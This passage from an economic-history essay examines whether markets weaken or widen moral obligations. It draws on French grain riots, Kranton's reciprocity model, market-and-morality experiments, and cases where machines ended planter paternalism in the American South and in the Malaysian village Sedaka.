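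One bad season could not prove that free trade caused hunger, as Turgot's critics claimed. The bad harvest would have raised prices under the old rules too, and the police had released less grain than usual from the royal stores in the two years before. Merchants had had only a few months to build up the trade that was supposed to relieve a shortage.

People rioted in districts that had grain to spare, where dealers were buying it up to sell elsewhere. Under the old rules, such a district could have kept its grain and its low price when its neighbours went short. Free trade took away that protection, and people there paid more so that others could eat. Adam Smith would have said that the system was working, but to people in the market who saw carts leave while the price of bread rose, it looked like robbery. Officials no longer had any obligation to stop the carts.

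The French government had far more force than any English magistrate, and it used some 25,000 soldiers, who made 162 arrests. The authorities hanged two rioters in Paris, one a boy of sixteen. But the government also sent supplies to the worst-affected provinces and ordered grain owners to sell at a fixed price.

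## Whether markets weaken moral obligations or widen them

When dealers carted grain out of French market towns in the spring of 1775, the townspeople lost a protection they had long relied on, but strangers in hungrier places got more to eat. Some writers see the townspeople's loss as typical and argue that markets dissolve moral obligations. Others argue that trade teaches people to deal fairly with strangers, and so widens the circle of people they feel obligations to. Since about 2000, economists and anthropologists have tested these ideas with games, folk tales and census records.

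### Land and labour for sale

The Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi made the best-known case against markets in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He defined a commodity as something people produce to sell. Labour and land don't fit this definition, because labour is what people do with their lives and nobody produced land. A market economy has to treat both as commodities anyway, and lets wages and rents move with supply and demand. Polanyi argued that in most earlier societies people got land and work through their family, village or lord, and that the same ties obliged others to help them in a bad year. An employer who hires by the week has no such obligation after paying the week's wages.

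This goes further than Thompson, who was writing mainly about bread. A crowd could force down the price of wheat, but a labourer whom nobody would hire still could not afford it.

Polanyi probably made the break too sharp. English people had bought land and hired labour for centuries before 1795, and Defoe's cloth worker told a magistrate in 1724 that he was his own master. Polanyi also did not explain why buying and selling should stop an employer who pays wages from feeling obliged to feed his workers in a dearth. Some employers still felt that obligation.

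### Why a larger market makes it easier to leave

The economist Rachel Kranton (1996) offered a reason that does not require anyone to become less moral. *Reciprocal Exchange* models people who can get what they need in two ways. They can use the market, where they need money and have to search for someone selling what they want, or they can rely on a partner they know well, who helps when asked and expects help later. No court enforces this arrangement. If one partner refuses a favour, the relationship ends and both have to use the market.

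The size of the market therefore determines how much someone loses by refusing a favour. When few people buy and sell, trading partners are hard to find, and losing a reciprocal relationship does serious harm. As more people join the market, finding a trading partner gets easier and the loss matters less. People in reciprocal relationships then start to refuse the most demanding favours. Each can now expect less from the other, which makes the relationship less valuable and refusing even more tempting.

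In Kranton's model, a partner does a favour that costs c only if

c ≤ δ²V(c) − δM

Here V(c) is the value of a relationship in which both partners do every favour costing c or less, and M is the value of leaving for the market. The factor δ discounts later benefits, like d in the earlier model of patron and client. It applies twice to the relationship and once to the market because someone who has just done a favour waits longer to benefit from the relationship than from the market. The table applies the condition to invented numbers. A favour is worth 10 to the receiver and costs the giver anything from 0 to 10, with all costs equally likely. Each partner wants the other's help half the time, and δ is 0.9.

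| Present value of leaving (δM) | Costliest favour that partners will do | Value of the relationship to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| 2.5 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| 2.7 | None | 0 |

The relationship weakens slowly and then collapses. In the fourth row, it is still worth about four times as much to each partner as the market, yet a slightly better market destroys it. Both partners would prefer to keep it, but whoever has to do a large favour today can avoid the whole burden by refusing, while the benefits of staying come later. Kranton concluded that a large market can destroy reciprocity even where reciprocity serves people better.

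She used the !Kung of the Kalahari desert as an example, relying on the archaeologist John Yellen. !Kung hunters shared the meat of large animals with people outside their families, who then owed them a share later. Huts faced the centre of the camp and hearths stood outside, so everyone could see what everyone else ate. After Botswana's government encouraged trade with them, the !Kung began to hoard goods. They moved their hearths indoors and stopped facing their huts inwards. Yellen thought they did this partly because they were ashamed of not sharing. This fits the model, though the !Kung also took up farming in the same period, and settled people can store things that hunters would have to carry.

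This shame is absent from Kranton's model, in which partners help each other only because they benefit from it. The !Kung apparently went on believing that they ought to share for some time after they had stopped, much as Scott's Vietnamese tenants went on believing that landlords owed them help.

Reciprocity can also harm the people it excludes. Kranton cites the political scientist Diane Singerman's work on Cairo, where people used connections to find jobs and get subsidised laundry soap. So many people did this that anyone without connections found it hard to get either. A very poor person with a little money but nothing to offer in return for help might do better in an anonymous market than among people who help only their friends.

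Kranton's partners are equals, unlike a landlord and his tenant. A landlord who can hire strangers by the day loses little by refusing to help a tenant. A tenant who can find work elsewhere can bargain harder by threatening to leave, but the landlord also has less reason to feed him through a bad winter if he may be gone by spring. A labour market can therefore make labourers freer and better paid on average while ending the help they used to get in the worst years.

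### What formal credit does to mutual aid

Lending is a good place to look for this effect, because loans from neighbours and banks serve much the same purpose. Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Gift-Giving, Quasi-Credit and Reciprocity*, modelled villagers who insure one another against bad years, but only while the help they expect in return is worth what they give. Another source of emergency money should weaken that exchange.

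*The Hazards of Piecemeal Reform* (1999), by Kranton and the economist Anand Swamy, describes a case in colonial India. The British set up civil courts in the Bombay Deccan, a farming region in the west, which made it easier for lenders to recover debts. More lenders began competing for borrowers. But a moneylender who supported a farmer through a failed harvest could no longer count on the farmer to keep borrowing from him, so lenders had less reason to help and farmers were more exposed in bad years. In 1875 farmers in the Deccan attacked moneylenders and burned the records of their debts. The moneylenders were patrons of a kind, so this case is closer than most to the English one.

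Abhijit Banerjee, Emily Breza and colleagues provide modern evidence in *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit Markets* (2024). They surveyed 75 villages in the south Indian state of Karnataka, 43 of which gained access to microfinance (small loans from a formal lender). Social ties between households shrank more in those 43 villages than in the others. Ties between households that were unlikely to take a loan disappeared at least as often as other ties. The researchers found the same pattern in the city of Hyderabad, where a lender had randomly chosen which neighbourhoods to enter first. Households unlikely to borrow lost the most informal credit and insurance.

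Because the choice in Hyderabad was random, this is unusually strong evidence that a formal market can weaken mutual aid. People who could use the new loans got something in exchange for the ties they gave up, but their neighbours who could not use them lost the ties anyway. Most of these ties were between ordinary neighbours, though, so the study is not direct evidence of how rich people treat dependants.

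### Fines, payments and motives

Money may also change how people feel about a duty. The economist Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets and other economic institutions affect what people value as well as what they can get. In *The Moral Economy* (2016), he warned that incentives can displace the moral motives they are supposed to reinforce.

One of Bowles's main examples is an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay behind. When six centres introduced a small fine, roughly twice as many parents came late, and lateness did not fall again after the centres dropped the fine. He argues that parents had seen punctuality as an obligation to the teachers, and that the fine made lateness look like something they could buy.

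By the same reasoning, a ratepayer at Whittlesford in 1802 who had helped to pay for cheap rye flour may have felt that he had no further duty to the hungry, though this is only a guess. The Haifa fine was also very small, and a large one would presumably have made the parents arrive on time. Bowles helped organise a project that found people in market societies to be more generous to strangers, and he did not conclude that markets make people selfish in general.

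### Commerce and strangers

Eighteenth-century philosophers often thought that trade improved people. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce "polishes and softens barbaric ways", an idea historians call *doux commerce* (gentle commerce). A trader who depends on foreigners has reasons to tolerate their customs and keep his word. *Markets and Morality*, an experimental study, places the theory in the period when Europeans were colonising much of the rest of the world. The slave trade was among the most profitable forms of commerce in Montesquieu's day.

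The American historian Thomas Haskell tried to explain why people in what were then the most commercial countries turned against slavery. In *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility* (1985), he argued that people act on a moral rule in favour of helping strangers only if they also believe they are involved in the suffering and know of a way to stop it that is familiar and easy enough to use. Most people today could save a starving stranger abroad by selling a car and paying for food, but few feel guilty for not doing so, because convention puts the stranger outside their responsibility.

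Haskell thought the market moved those limits. It rewarded people who kept promises and thought about the distant effects of what they did, as a merchant had to when he sent goods across an ocean and waited a year for payment. People who got used to acting at a distance in business began to think they could do something about distant suffering. The Quakers, prominent in both trade and the campaign against slavery, are his best example.

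David Brion Davis, a leading historian of antislavery, replied that Haskell had neglected class interest. In Davis's account, British reformers who condemned slavery abroad also made wage labour at home look free and therefore acceptable, even when wages were very low. He did not accuse them of hypocrisy, but he thought their humanitarianism was selective in ways that suited employers. Seymour Drescher raised a different difficulty in 1994. The Dutch had one of the most commercial societies in Europe but only a weak antislavery movement. They did not free the slaves in their Caribbean colonies until 1863, thirty years after Parliament passed Britain's abolition act.

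The Dutch case suggests that commerce was not enough on its own, though it may have helped. Davis's objection matters more for the English poor. If Haskell is right, a merchant of 1800 could sincerely feel responsible for people on a sugar plantation and still see no reason to sell his neighbours cheap corn. He would sympathise with more people than his grandfather did, but no particular person could claim anything from him.

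### The price of a mouse

The most famous experiment on the subject appears to show that markets corrupt people. Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, gave people a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were real animals that a laboratory no longer needed and would otherwise have killed. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. Taking the money therefore meant letting a mouse die that the participant could have saved, which is closer to refusing aid than to doing harm.

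According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46 per cent of 124 people who decided alone accepted €10 or less to let a mouse die. Another 72 people formed pairs of a buyer and a seller, who could bargain over €20 if they let the mouse die. In these pairs, 72 per cent of sellers accepted €10 or less, as did 76 per cent in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers. The price also fell over time in the larger market, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the nine sellers were bound to be left without a buyer. Sellers therefore had a reason to undercut one another regardless of how they felt about letting a mouse die.

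Falk and Szech thought that trading partners share the guilt, and that each person in a large market can say his own choice makes no difference. In the university's announcement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk put the excuse this way: "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." An English farmer who sold to a distant dealer in 1795 could have made the same excuse.

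But the people who decided alone did so once, while those in the markets traded for ten rounds. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of trading from that of repetition. Of their 666 participants in Zurich, 404 could either take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity, enough for one operation on a leprosy patient in India. Some decided without bargaining and others bargained in pairs, and within each group some did this once and others ten times. Another 200 were each paired with a decision-maker but had no say. The remaining 62 only judged whether taking the money was acceptable, and 61 of them expected most people to call it socially inappropriate, so the choice was clearly a moral one.

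| Share who would take 10 francs or less | Once | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without bargaining | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in pairs | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The top left and bottom right figures differ by 33 percentage points, which reproduces the original result. But 28 of those points appear without any bargaining. Trading made almost no difference to people who decided once, and the remaining 5 points in the ten-round groups could easily be due to chance.

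The effect of repetition comes partly from the way both teams counted. They classified people by the lowest price they accepted in any of the ten rounds, so one low price was enough to count someone as having given in. Bartling and colleagues found that 57 of the 98 people who decided ten times without bargaining changed their price at least once. About 90 per cent of these 57 would take 10 francs or less in their least generous choice, but only 42 per cent would in their most generous, about the same as among people who decided once. Some may have felt that behaving well in one round entitled them to take the money in another. When the researchers used each person's median price instead, the shares who would take 10 francs or less after ten rounds were 57.1 per cent without bargaining and 56.6 per cent with it.

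The mouse experiment therefore does not show that trading erodes morals. Bartling and colleagues were careful not to claim the opposite, since with about a hundred people in each group they could have missed an effect of ten points. All their participants had also grown up in market societies. An experiment with three minutes of bargaining can test whether trading immediately makes people behave worse, but it can't show what happens to a village over fifty years.

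### Fair offers in small societies

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied longer exposure to markets by taking economic games to small communities of hunters, herders and farmers. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with an anonymous partner, who has to accept the offer. In the ultimatum game, the partner can refuse, and then neither gets anything. A third game added an onlooker who could pay to punish a mean offer. Henrich and colleagues (2010) measured dependence on markets in 15 populations by the share of calories that people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered.

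Communities that bought more of their food made more equal offers. Henrich wrote on the economics website Evonomics that this held in all three games after the team allowed for income, wealth, education, age, sex, household size, community size and religion. Followers of Christianity or Islam also offered more than followers of local religions. The dictator game is the most revealing of the three because the partner cannot refuse the offer, punish the giver or find out who gave him the money.

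According to *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, the link between markets and good treatment of strangers among Oromo herders in Ethiopia does not seem to come from generous people moving closer to markets. Devesh Rustagi tested this explanation among the herders, whose customary rights tie them to their land, so they could not easily move closer to a market town. However, *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity*, a review of the field, mentions a study by David Tracer that found only weak support for the link.

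The games can be unreliable. The Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian Amazon, offered 32 per cent on average in one dictator-game study and 5.9 per cent in another. *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared*, which reported the lower figure, suggests that the results may have differed because people in the earlier study had played several games in a row and had twice as much money to divide. A measure that can vary this much among the same people is a weak basis for comparing societies.

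Anonymity is a problem too, since villagers seldom deal with anyone anonymously. In *Know your neighbor* (Sircar, Turley and colleagues, 2018), 632 villagers in Sierra Leone played the ultimatum game in pairs, and givers offered more on average when they knew who the receiver was. Someone who makes a low offer to an anonymous receiver may therefore still be generous to a neighbour.

In an experiment in Greenland, researchers gave 543 people in 13 villages the chance to break a rule, and compared villagers who took part in the market economy with others in the same village who did not. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), people in the market economy behaved better towards anonymous others and treated everyone alike, while those outside it treated people from their own village better than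 strangers. Comparing people within villages removes many differences between places, but people who already thought this way may have been the ones who took jobs in the market.

### Folk tales and railways

In *Market exposure and human morality* (2023), the economist Benjamin Enke looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale, using a catalogue of the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He measured the importance of markets by how many concepts such as trade, money and profit appeared in a society's tales. He also measured how often the tales used universalist concepts such as fairness and justice compared with group-based ones such as family, homeland and obedience.

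Societies whose markets index was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on universalism. They also scored higher on trust, helpfulness, guilt, shame and anger. The relation held between societies less than 100 kilometres apart. Enke also found some evidence that markets had a causal effect, using old trade routes and local ecological diversity, which made trade more likely for reasons unrelated to morals. But the partial correlation with universalism was only 0.22, so markets account for roughly 5 per cent of the remaining variation. Enke also acknowledges that counting words ignores their context. For example, a tale about a greedy merchant and one about an honest merchant both count as mentioning trade.

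Enke's universalism score can rise because people talk more about fairness or because they talk less about family. A higher score therefore doesn't show whether duties to particular people weakened or whether people came to recognize other duties as well. Markets may not be the only cause either. In an article for the IMF (2025), Enke wrote that societies with looser kinship networks also tend to extend fairness to strangers.

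The best evidence that strangers can gain while dependants lose comes from the United States. Posch and Raz (2025), in *Doux Commerce*, studied the years from 1850 to 1920, when the railway network grew from about 9,000 to 238,000 miles. They calculated how easily each county could trade with the rest of the country, and compared counties whose access improved by different amounts. As market access grew, people became more trusting and tolerant and cooperated more with strangers, but gave less support to relatives.

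Railway companies may have built lines where people were already becoming more outward-looking. Posch and Raz addressed this in an earlier version, *Markets Make Humans WEIRDer* (2024), by using improvements in a county's market access that came from new lines hundreds of miles away. They also followed families who moved, and compared the names of children born before and after. Within about a year of moving to a better-connected county, parents began to choose names less typical of their local community. The change was concentrated among people in trades that depended on distant markets, such as farming and wholesaling. In the 2025 version, they found no systematic sign that better-connected counties had attracted people who already held universalist values.

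*Do Markets Make Us Moral?* (2026), a summary on Slashdot, reports that orphans, disabled people and the elderly became less likely to live with relatives who cared for them. These are the people most likely to lose help if it depends on what they can give back. But they were not necessarily worse off, since a county with more trade might also have been able to pay for an orphanage or an asylum. The study is strong evidence that markets weaken some personal duties, but because relatives are not the same as patrons, it does not show whether rich Americans felt less obliged to their farmhands.

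### What a fair offer costs

Most of these experiments measure giving that demands little of the giver. A player in the dictator game gives away, once, part of a sum the experimenter has just handed him. The subscribers at Sherborne gave up their own money for about fourteen weeks, and many English landowners faced the same demand in every dearth. Someone who splits ten francs equally with a stranger might well refuse to support a widow through the winter, and the !Kung hunter who had fed half his camp might have offered a stranger very little.

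Being fair in trade also differs from meeting the older duty to the poor. A corn dealer with a strong sense of market morality gives full measure, keeps his contracts and charges a Welsh miner the same as a Devon squire, but he can do all this while the miner goes hungry. A crowd in 1766 would have objected to his price but not to his honesty. Under the older duty, he might have sold corn cheaply to a neighbour and turned away a man from the next parish, as happened at Sherborne.

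The economist Marc Fleurbaey (2023) argues that market relations make people feel less strongly about each other. This is an improvement where they would otherwise fight over resources, but a loss where they might have cared for each other. A labourer might welcome the change with a cruel landlord and regret it with a kind one.

Markets therefore seem likely to have made many people fairer to strangers but less reliable as patrons, neighbours or relatives. The evidence for greater fairness covers more places but is mostly correlational. The evidence that markets weaken mutual aid is narrower, though the experiment in Hyderabad and the American railway study both support a causal effect. Neither kind of study includes observations of rich people deciding whether to keep supporting the poor at a real sacrifice to themselves.

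In a review of research on universalism, Enke describes an emerging consensus that moral differences between groups partly reflect which kind of morality helps them cooperate in production. If so, people would learn to be fair to strangers because strangers had become useful as customers and suppliers. It is unclear what they would then owe to someone with nothing to sell. The equal offers in dictator games are a hopeful sign, because the recipients could do nothing in return. But Henrich's players shared a windfall once, so their offers don't show whether they would keep giving year after year.

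## What happened when machines replaced dependent farm workers

For generations, cotton planters in the American South helped their workers through bad years. Machines took over the picking in the 1950s and 1960s. In the Malaysian village of Sedaka, machines replaced rice workers in about four years in the late 1970s. Most of the employers who had given help could still afford to afterwards, so the two cases come fairly close to showing how patrons behave once they no longer need their clients.

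### What cotton planters gave and what they got

After the abolition of slavery, cotton planters divided much of their land among tenants and sharecroppers, who farmed a plot in return for rent or a share of the crop. In *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (1993), the economists Alston and Ferrie describe the relationship as an implicit contract in which workers gave faithful service and planters gave things that money could not easily buy. According to their *The Economics of Paternalism* (1999), a loyal tenant might get credit, housing, fuel, medical care, a garden plot, permission to hunt, support in old age, enough to live on after a poor season and help with legal trouble.

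Planters gained workers who needed less watching. Cotton had to be weeded, thinned and harvested by hand, and a planter could not supervise every family on a large plantation. If a worker left in the autumn, the planter could lose part of the crop. Families who hoped for a loan next winter, or for help when they grew old, had a reason to work carefully and to stay.

This paternalism rested on racial coercion. Black southerners lived under segregation laws, had mostly lost the vote and faced periodic violence from whites. White tenants also had patrons, but black tenants needed them more, largely because they could not rely on the law. In a 1996 version of *Paternalism in agricultural labor contracts in the U.S. South*, Alston and Ferrie call protection from violence the most important benefit that workers received. Planters in effect received labour in return for this protection, while helping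 to maintain both the danger and the legal discrimination that made it necessary. Alston and Ferrie pointed out in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (1985) that a discriminatory state made the planters' protection more valuable.

Alston and Ferrie allow that some planters and workers may have been fond of each other, but their explanation does not depend on it. They also suggest that planters enjoyed workers' deference for its own sake. Both the affection and the enjoyment of deference could have survived mechanization, so either could have led planters to keep giving some aid.

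### Keeping federal welfare out of the cotton fields

A family that could expect a federal pension in old age would have had less reason to earn a planter's goodwill. Southern planters had the means to prevent this, because Southern members of Congress could block most welfare bills. The South elected almost only Democrats, so its members kept their seats for decades, and Congress gave committee chairs to its longest-serving members.

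The Social Security Act of 1935 set up federal old-age insurance and unemployment insurance but left out farm workers. Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury secretary, had warned that including them would cause administrative problems. Alston and Ferrie doubt that this was the real obstacle, since farm workers could have paid by sticking stamps in a book, the method Britain adopted for them in 1936. Congress recorded no votes on the question, so there is no record of which members wanted farm workers left out.

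States ran the other programmes, so southern politicians could keep those payments low. In 1934 the southern states that paid Mothers' Aid, a benefit for poor mothers, gave an average of $19.68 per recipient, 24 per cent less than the $25.82 average in other states. Louisiana and Georgia were later among the first states to adopt "employable mother" rules. Officials there could refuse aid to a family whose children were seven or older if they presumed the mother could find work in the fields.

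Planters welcomed federal crop subsidies, farm loans and flood control, but they turned against the Farm Security Administration, an agency that lent money to struggling tenants and often sought better terms in their contracts. In 1943, Southern members of Congress and their allies drastically cut the programmes that most threatened planters. This opposition is some of the best evidence for Alston and Ferrie's argument, because the agency did little to raise wages directly but offered tenants another patron.

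In a review for the Independent Institute, the historian J. Morgan Kousser argued that a wish to keep wages low could explain most of the rest. California growers showed their migrant workers hardly any paternalism, yet they too fought government interference in farm labour. Kousser added that probably nobody knows how common or generous planters' aid was. If it reached only a few favoured families, planters had little paternalism to protect. Alston and Ferrie had themselves written in 1985 that planters wanted labour both "cheap and dependent", and the two are hard to separate, since a worker who depends on his employer for his safety is unlikely to ask him for a rise.

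### The mechanical picker

Inventors had tried for about a century to build a machine that could pick cotton. In April 1948 the manufacturer International Harvester began commercial production of one that worked, which pushed moist, barbed spindles through the plant and pulled the cotton from its husk. Heinicke and Grove (2008), in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, traced how fast it spread. The table combines their dates with estimates of cost per pound, in 1960 prices, from Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*

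| Region | Machines pick 10% of crop | Years from 10% to 90% | Cost by machine and by hand, 1949 | Cost by machine and by hand, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 1951 | 11 | 6.9 and 13.1 cents | 3.3 and 10.5 cents |
| Mississippi Delta states | 1953 | 14 | 9.4 and 11.8 cents | 5.6 and 7.7 cents |
| Southeast | 1960 | 9 | 11.1 and 10.7 cents | 8.0 and 8.5 cents |

Workers first noticed the change in how much picking was left for them. A tenant farmer in Humphreys County, Mississippi, recalled that people had once picked the whole crop, but after the machines arrived "they started pickin' ends", the parts of the rows that the machines missed. Later the largest plantations hired no one to pick at all. Mae Bertha Carter, another Mississippi farm worker, left soon after the machines came. "That was the time we was told to leave the farm," she remembered.

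The most dramatic figures come from the Wilson plantation in Arkansas. Its owners told Alston and Ferrie that they had mechanised in virtually a single year in the early 1960s, and that their labour force fell from 10,000 to 100. The owners gave these figures in conversation and they may be inexact, but even if several hundred workers remained, almost all had gone.

Some planters apparently tried to soften the change. In 1954, two writers on the Delta reported that planter after planter had told them machines had not displaced one family, or even one person, from his land. LeRoy and Crowe, whom Grove and Heinicke quote, found that some planters waited for workers to leave and then did not replace them. This was a kind of obligation, though one that was fairly easy to meet when so many people were leaving anyway.

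Planters in the Delta were slow to adopt mechanical cotton picking, probably more because of weeds than out of loyalty to their workers. Picking by machine cost a fifth less than picking by hand in 1949, but planters there took until 1967 to pick nine-tenths of the crop that way. Cotton fields in the humid South needed hoeing every year, and until the late 1950s people did it better than any machine or chemical. A planter who dismissed his pickers in the autumn would have had nobody to weed the following summer. The Wilson plantation cut its labour force at about the time herbicides were making hoeing unnecessary.

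Heinicke and Grove also found little evidence that southern customs slowed mechanisation. Paternalism existed in both the Delta and the Southeast. In the Southeast, machines remained more expensive than hand labour until about 1960, but planters there then mechanised faster than growers anywhere else. If they felt obliged to keep employing people, they did not act on it for long once machines were cheaper.

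### Whether workers left first

All of this assumes planters stopped needing workers. But if workers left for better jobs in the cities, and planters bought machines because they had nobody to pick the cotton, then the workers ended the arrangement, and the case shows very little about whether rich people keep their obligations.

Two earlier estimates supported this second account. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 per cent of the fall in cotton-picking labour to higher factory wages and 21 per cent to machines. Donald Holley, using a similar method, put the shares at 60 and 40 per cent. Some planters gave the same explanation. In 1950, between 75 and 100 growers in South Carolina bought machines in case of a labour shortage but still had the crop picked by hand.

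The main difficulty with this account is that the pay rate for picking fell by 31 per cent in real terms between 1949 and 1964, about twice as fast as the price of cotton. If city jobs had been drawing workers away faster than planters could spare them, planters would have had to pay more for picking.

Grove and Heinicke re-examined the question for twelve states over these years, using better data on the cost of picking by hand and including the price of cotton and government farm programmes as well as wages and machines. In the version of their model that fits best with their other results, cheaper machines account for 47 per cent of the yearly decline in hand-picked cotton and better wages elsewhere for 4 per cent. If they assume that higher yields had no effect on how many workers planters wanted, machines account for 10 per cent and wages for 26 per cent, but they consider that assumption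 questionable. In simpler estimates, machines account for 56 to 65 per cent and city wages for none. The exact proportions are uncertain, but falling demand for workers seems to have mattered more than the attraction of the cities.

They also found a large effect from the Soil Bank, a federal programme that paid growers to plant grass on cotton land. In 1958 it took 4.9 million acres out of cotton. While it operated, hand-picked cotton fell by at least 14 per cent a year, about one and a half times the average rate. Growers received roughly what the land would have earned, but pickers lost the work, and proposals to pay for their retraining or relocation failed.

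Their study measures how much cotton was picked by hand, not how many people left. In earlier work, Heinicke estimated that the mechanical picker alone caused at most a quarter of black migration in the 1950s. Many people had already left for war work in the 1940s, when cities were competing for their labor. Others lost their work and stayed, which may help explain why poverty persisted in parts of the rural South.

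Planters had also begun to shed tenants before they had a machine that could pick. In *Labor for the Picking*, Whatley presents evidence that landlords in the 1930s replaced share tenants and mules with wage labourers and tractors. He attributes this to the Depression and to federal farm policy, which made land more valuable without giving tenants a secure right to a share. These landlords still needed pickers every autumn, but not the same families all year, so paternalism was probably weakening before machines replaced most of the remaining workers.

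### Why southern congressmen stopped resisting

According to the publisher's summary of their book, *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, Alston and Ferrie (1999) argue that planters lost their desire to fight federal welfare only when machines and related technology arrived in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Southern congressmen then let welfare programmes expand in ways that suited them, including President Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programmes of the mid-1960s.

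The economist Collins, in a review of *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, suggests that planters may even have wanted this expansion. They had implicitly promised to support old workers who were now only an expense, and federal taxpayers could take over that expense. Similarly, at Whittlesford in 1802, ratepayers took over the cost of cheap rye from the farmer who sold it. A planter who felt some duty towards an old tenant could tell himself that somebody was now looking after her.

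The dates fit this account only in part. Kousser pointed out that Congress brought farm workers into Social Security in 1950, 1954 and 1956. The last step came four years before machines were picking a tenth of the crop in the Southeast. If southern congressmen were protecting paternalism, they gave up an important part of it while most planters there still needed hand pickers. The Great Society fits the account better, since machines were by then spreading quickly through the whole cotton belt.

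Civil rights are the main rival explanation. Nearly 40 per cent of black adults in the South had registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Southern cities and suburbs were growing, Republicans were beginning to win seats, and congressmen who expected new voters had reasons to stop listening mainly to planters. Kousser thought only direct evidence, such as congressmen's papers, could show that mechanisation was the chief cause.

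Civil rights also weaken the test because paternalism might have declined even without machines. Black workers had valued a planter's protection because the law did not protect them, and they needed the planter less as the law improved. The causes also affected each other. Displaced workers who moved north could vote there, and their arrival helped turn race relations from a southern matter into a national one.

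One way to test Alston and Ferrie's argument would be to compare cotton districts that mechanised early with others that mechanised late but had similar numbers of black voters. If they are right, congressmen from the first group should have stopped opposing welfare sooner. For now, mechanisation probably made planters less determined to resist welfare, but it is much less certain that they would have allowed the same programmes without pressure from voters and the rest of the country.

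The southern case also lacks good evidence about the aid itself. Nobody knows how much planters gave in 1940, so nobody can say how quickly they stopped or how many kept helping old tenants after the machines came.

### Sedaka before and after the combine

The Malaysian case covers far fewer people but in much more detail. Scott, whose safety-first theory had come from Vietnam and Burma, spent fourteen months between 1978 and 1980 in a rice-growing village of about seventy households in the state of Kedah, which he called Sedaka to protect its residents. A Japanese researcher, Kenzo Horii, had studied land tenure there a decade earlier, before the changes began, so in *Weapons of the Weak* Scott (1985) could compare some of his own findings with Horii's.

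An irrigation scheme allowed farmers to grow two crops a year from the early 1970s. At first nearly everyone gained, because the poor had twice as much planting and harvesting to do. Wages rose too. The cost of cutting and threshing a relong of rice (about 0.7 acres) rose from M$28 (Malaysian dollars) in 1971 to M$60 in 1976, while consumer prices rose by 44 per cent. Labourers were now in a stronger bargaining position, but their high wages, together with limits on bringing in workers from Thailand, helped make it profitable to replace them with combine harvesters.

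Combines first appeared near the village of Sedaka in mid-1976. Syndicates of businessmen owned the machines, which cost almost M$200,000 each. Combines harvested 15 per cent of Sedaka's rice land in the irrigated season of 1977, 60 per cent two years later and more than 80 per cent in 1980. Large farmers hired them first, but some poor ones followed. A man who paid for a machine to harvest his own small plot could earn good wages on other people's land during the busiest weeks. This made sense for each family, but together these choices helped to eliminate the paid work the families were hoping to do.

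Scott calculated that wages across the region fell by about 44 per cent, because cutting and threshing made up about 55 per cent of what farmers paid in wages and combines did this work on about 80 per cent of the land. For a typical small farm household, wages fell from M$350 to M$196 a year. Some families in Sedaka lost much more. Karim, who rented only two relong, had earned M$300 to M$400 a season from threshing and now earned about M$100. Rosni, a widow with five children at home, had earned M$350 a season cutting rice with her eldest daughter, and their earnings fell to M$70. These figures come mostly from people's memories, but the losses are too large for small errors to matter.

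The hand work that remained was harder. Most of it was in deep or waterlogged fields that the machines could not enter, and it was paid by the task. A villager named Mustafa complained, "These days they give poor people only the ditches to harvest." The tenant in Mississippi had said almost the same thing about the ends of the rows.

Other changes affected what employers and landlords gave beyond wages and land.

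| Custom | Earlier practice | By 1979–80 |
|---|---|---|
| Midday meal for women who transplanted rice | Customary until 1978 | Gone, or deducted from pay |
| Wages paid months in advance | Common | Almost all farmers had stopped |
| Gift of rice to harvest workers as a private religious tithe | Widespread, though never universal | Rare |
| Gleaning after the harvest | At least 14 families in 1978 | Almost impossible |
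| Lower rent after a bad harvest | Possible in most tenancies in 1967 | Ruled out in more than half |
| Rent due before planting | Rare before 1970 | Nearly half of tenancies |

Women who transplanted rice lost their meal while Scott was in the village. They had received M$35 a relong and a good lunch of fish curry or sticky rice with prawns. Some farmers reduced the lunch to dry bread and tea. Others let the women choose between M$35 without food and M$32 with it, a wage cut of about 9 per cent, and most chose the money.

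Combine harvesters ended gleaning without anyone having to refuse the gleaners permission. Before the combines, poor women and children went through the fields after threshing and beat out the grain left on the stalks. A family typically got three or four sacks this way, and one landless couple and their daughter got as many as fifteen, enough to feed them for much of the year. The combines left almost nothing on the stalks, so the couple began following the machines and picking up the grain that spilled at sharp turns.

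Poor households also held fewer and smaller feasts because they could no longer afford them. In the good years of the early 1970s, they had celebrated marriages in a style previously confined to better-off families. As their feasts declined, they lost social standing as well as good meals. In the preface to *Weapons of the Weak*, Scott describes the poor as struggling to keep "the minimal cultural decencies of citizenship" in the village.

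### Which gifts the machine ended

The timing of these changes suggests that they had two separate causes. Landlords began to demand rent in advance mostly in the first two years of double-cropping, several years before combines reached Sedaka. At that time landlords still depended heavily on village labour, and large farmers needed workers more than ever. Landlords could get better terms anyway because tenants had a little money for the first time, land was more profitable, and other people were willing to rent it. Combines did not cause the shift in rents, though they later encouraged landlords to farm for themselves or to lease large blocks of land to businessmen.

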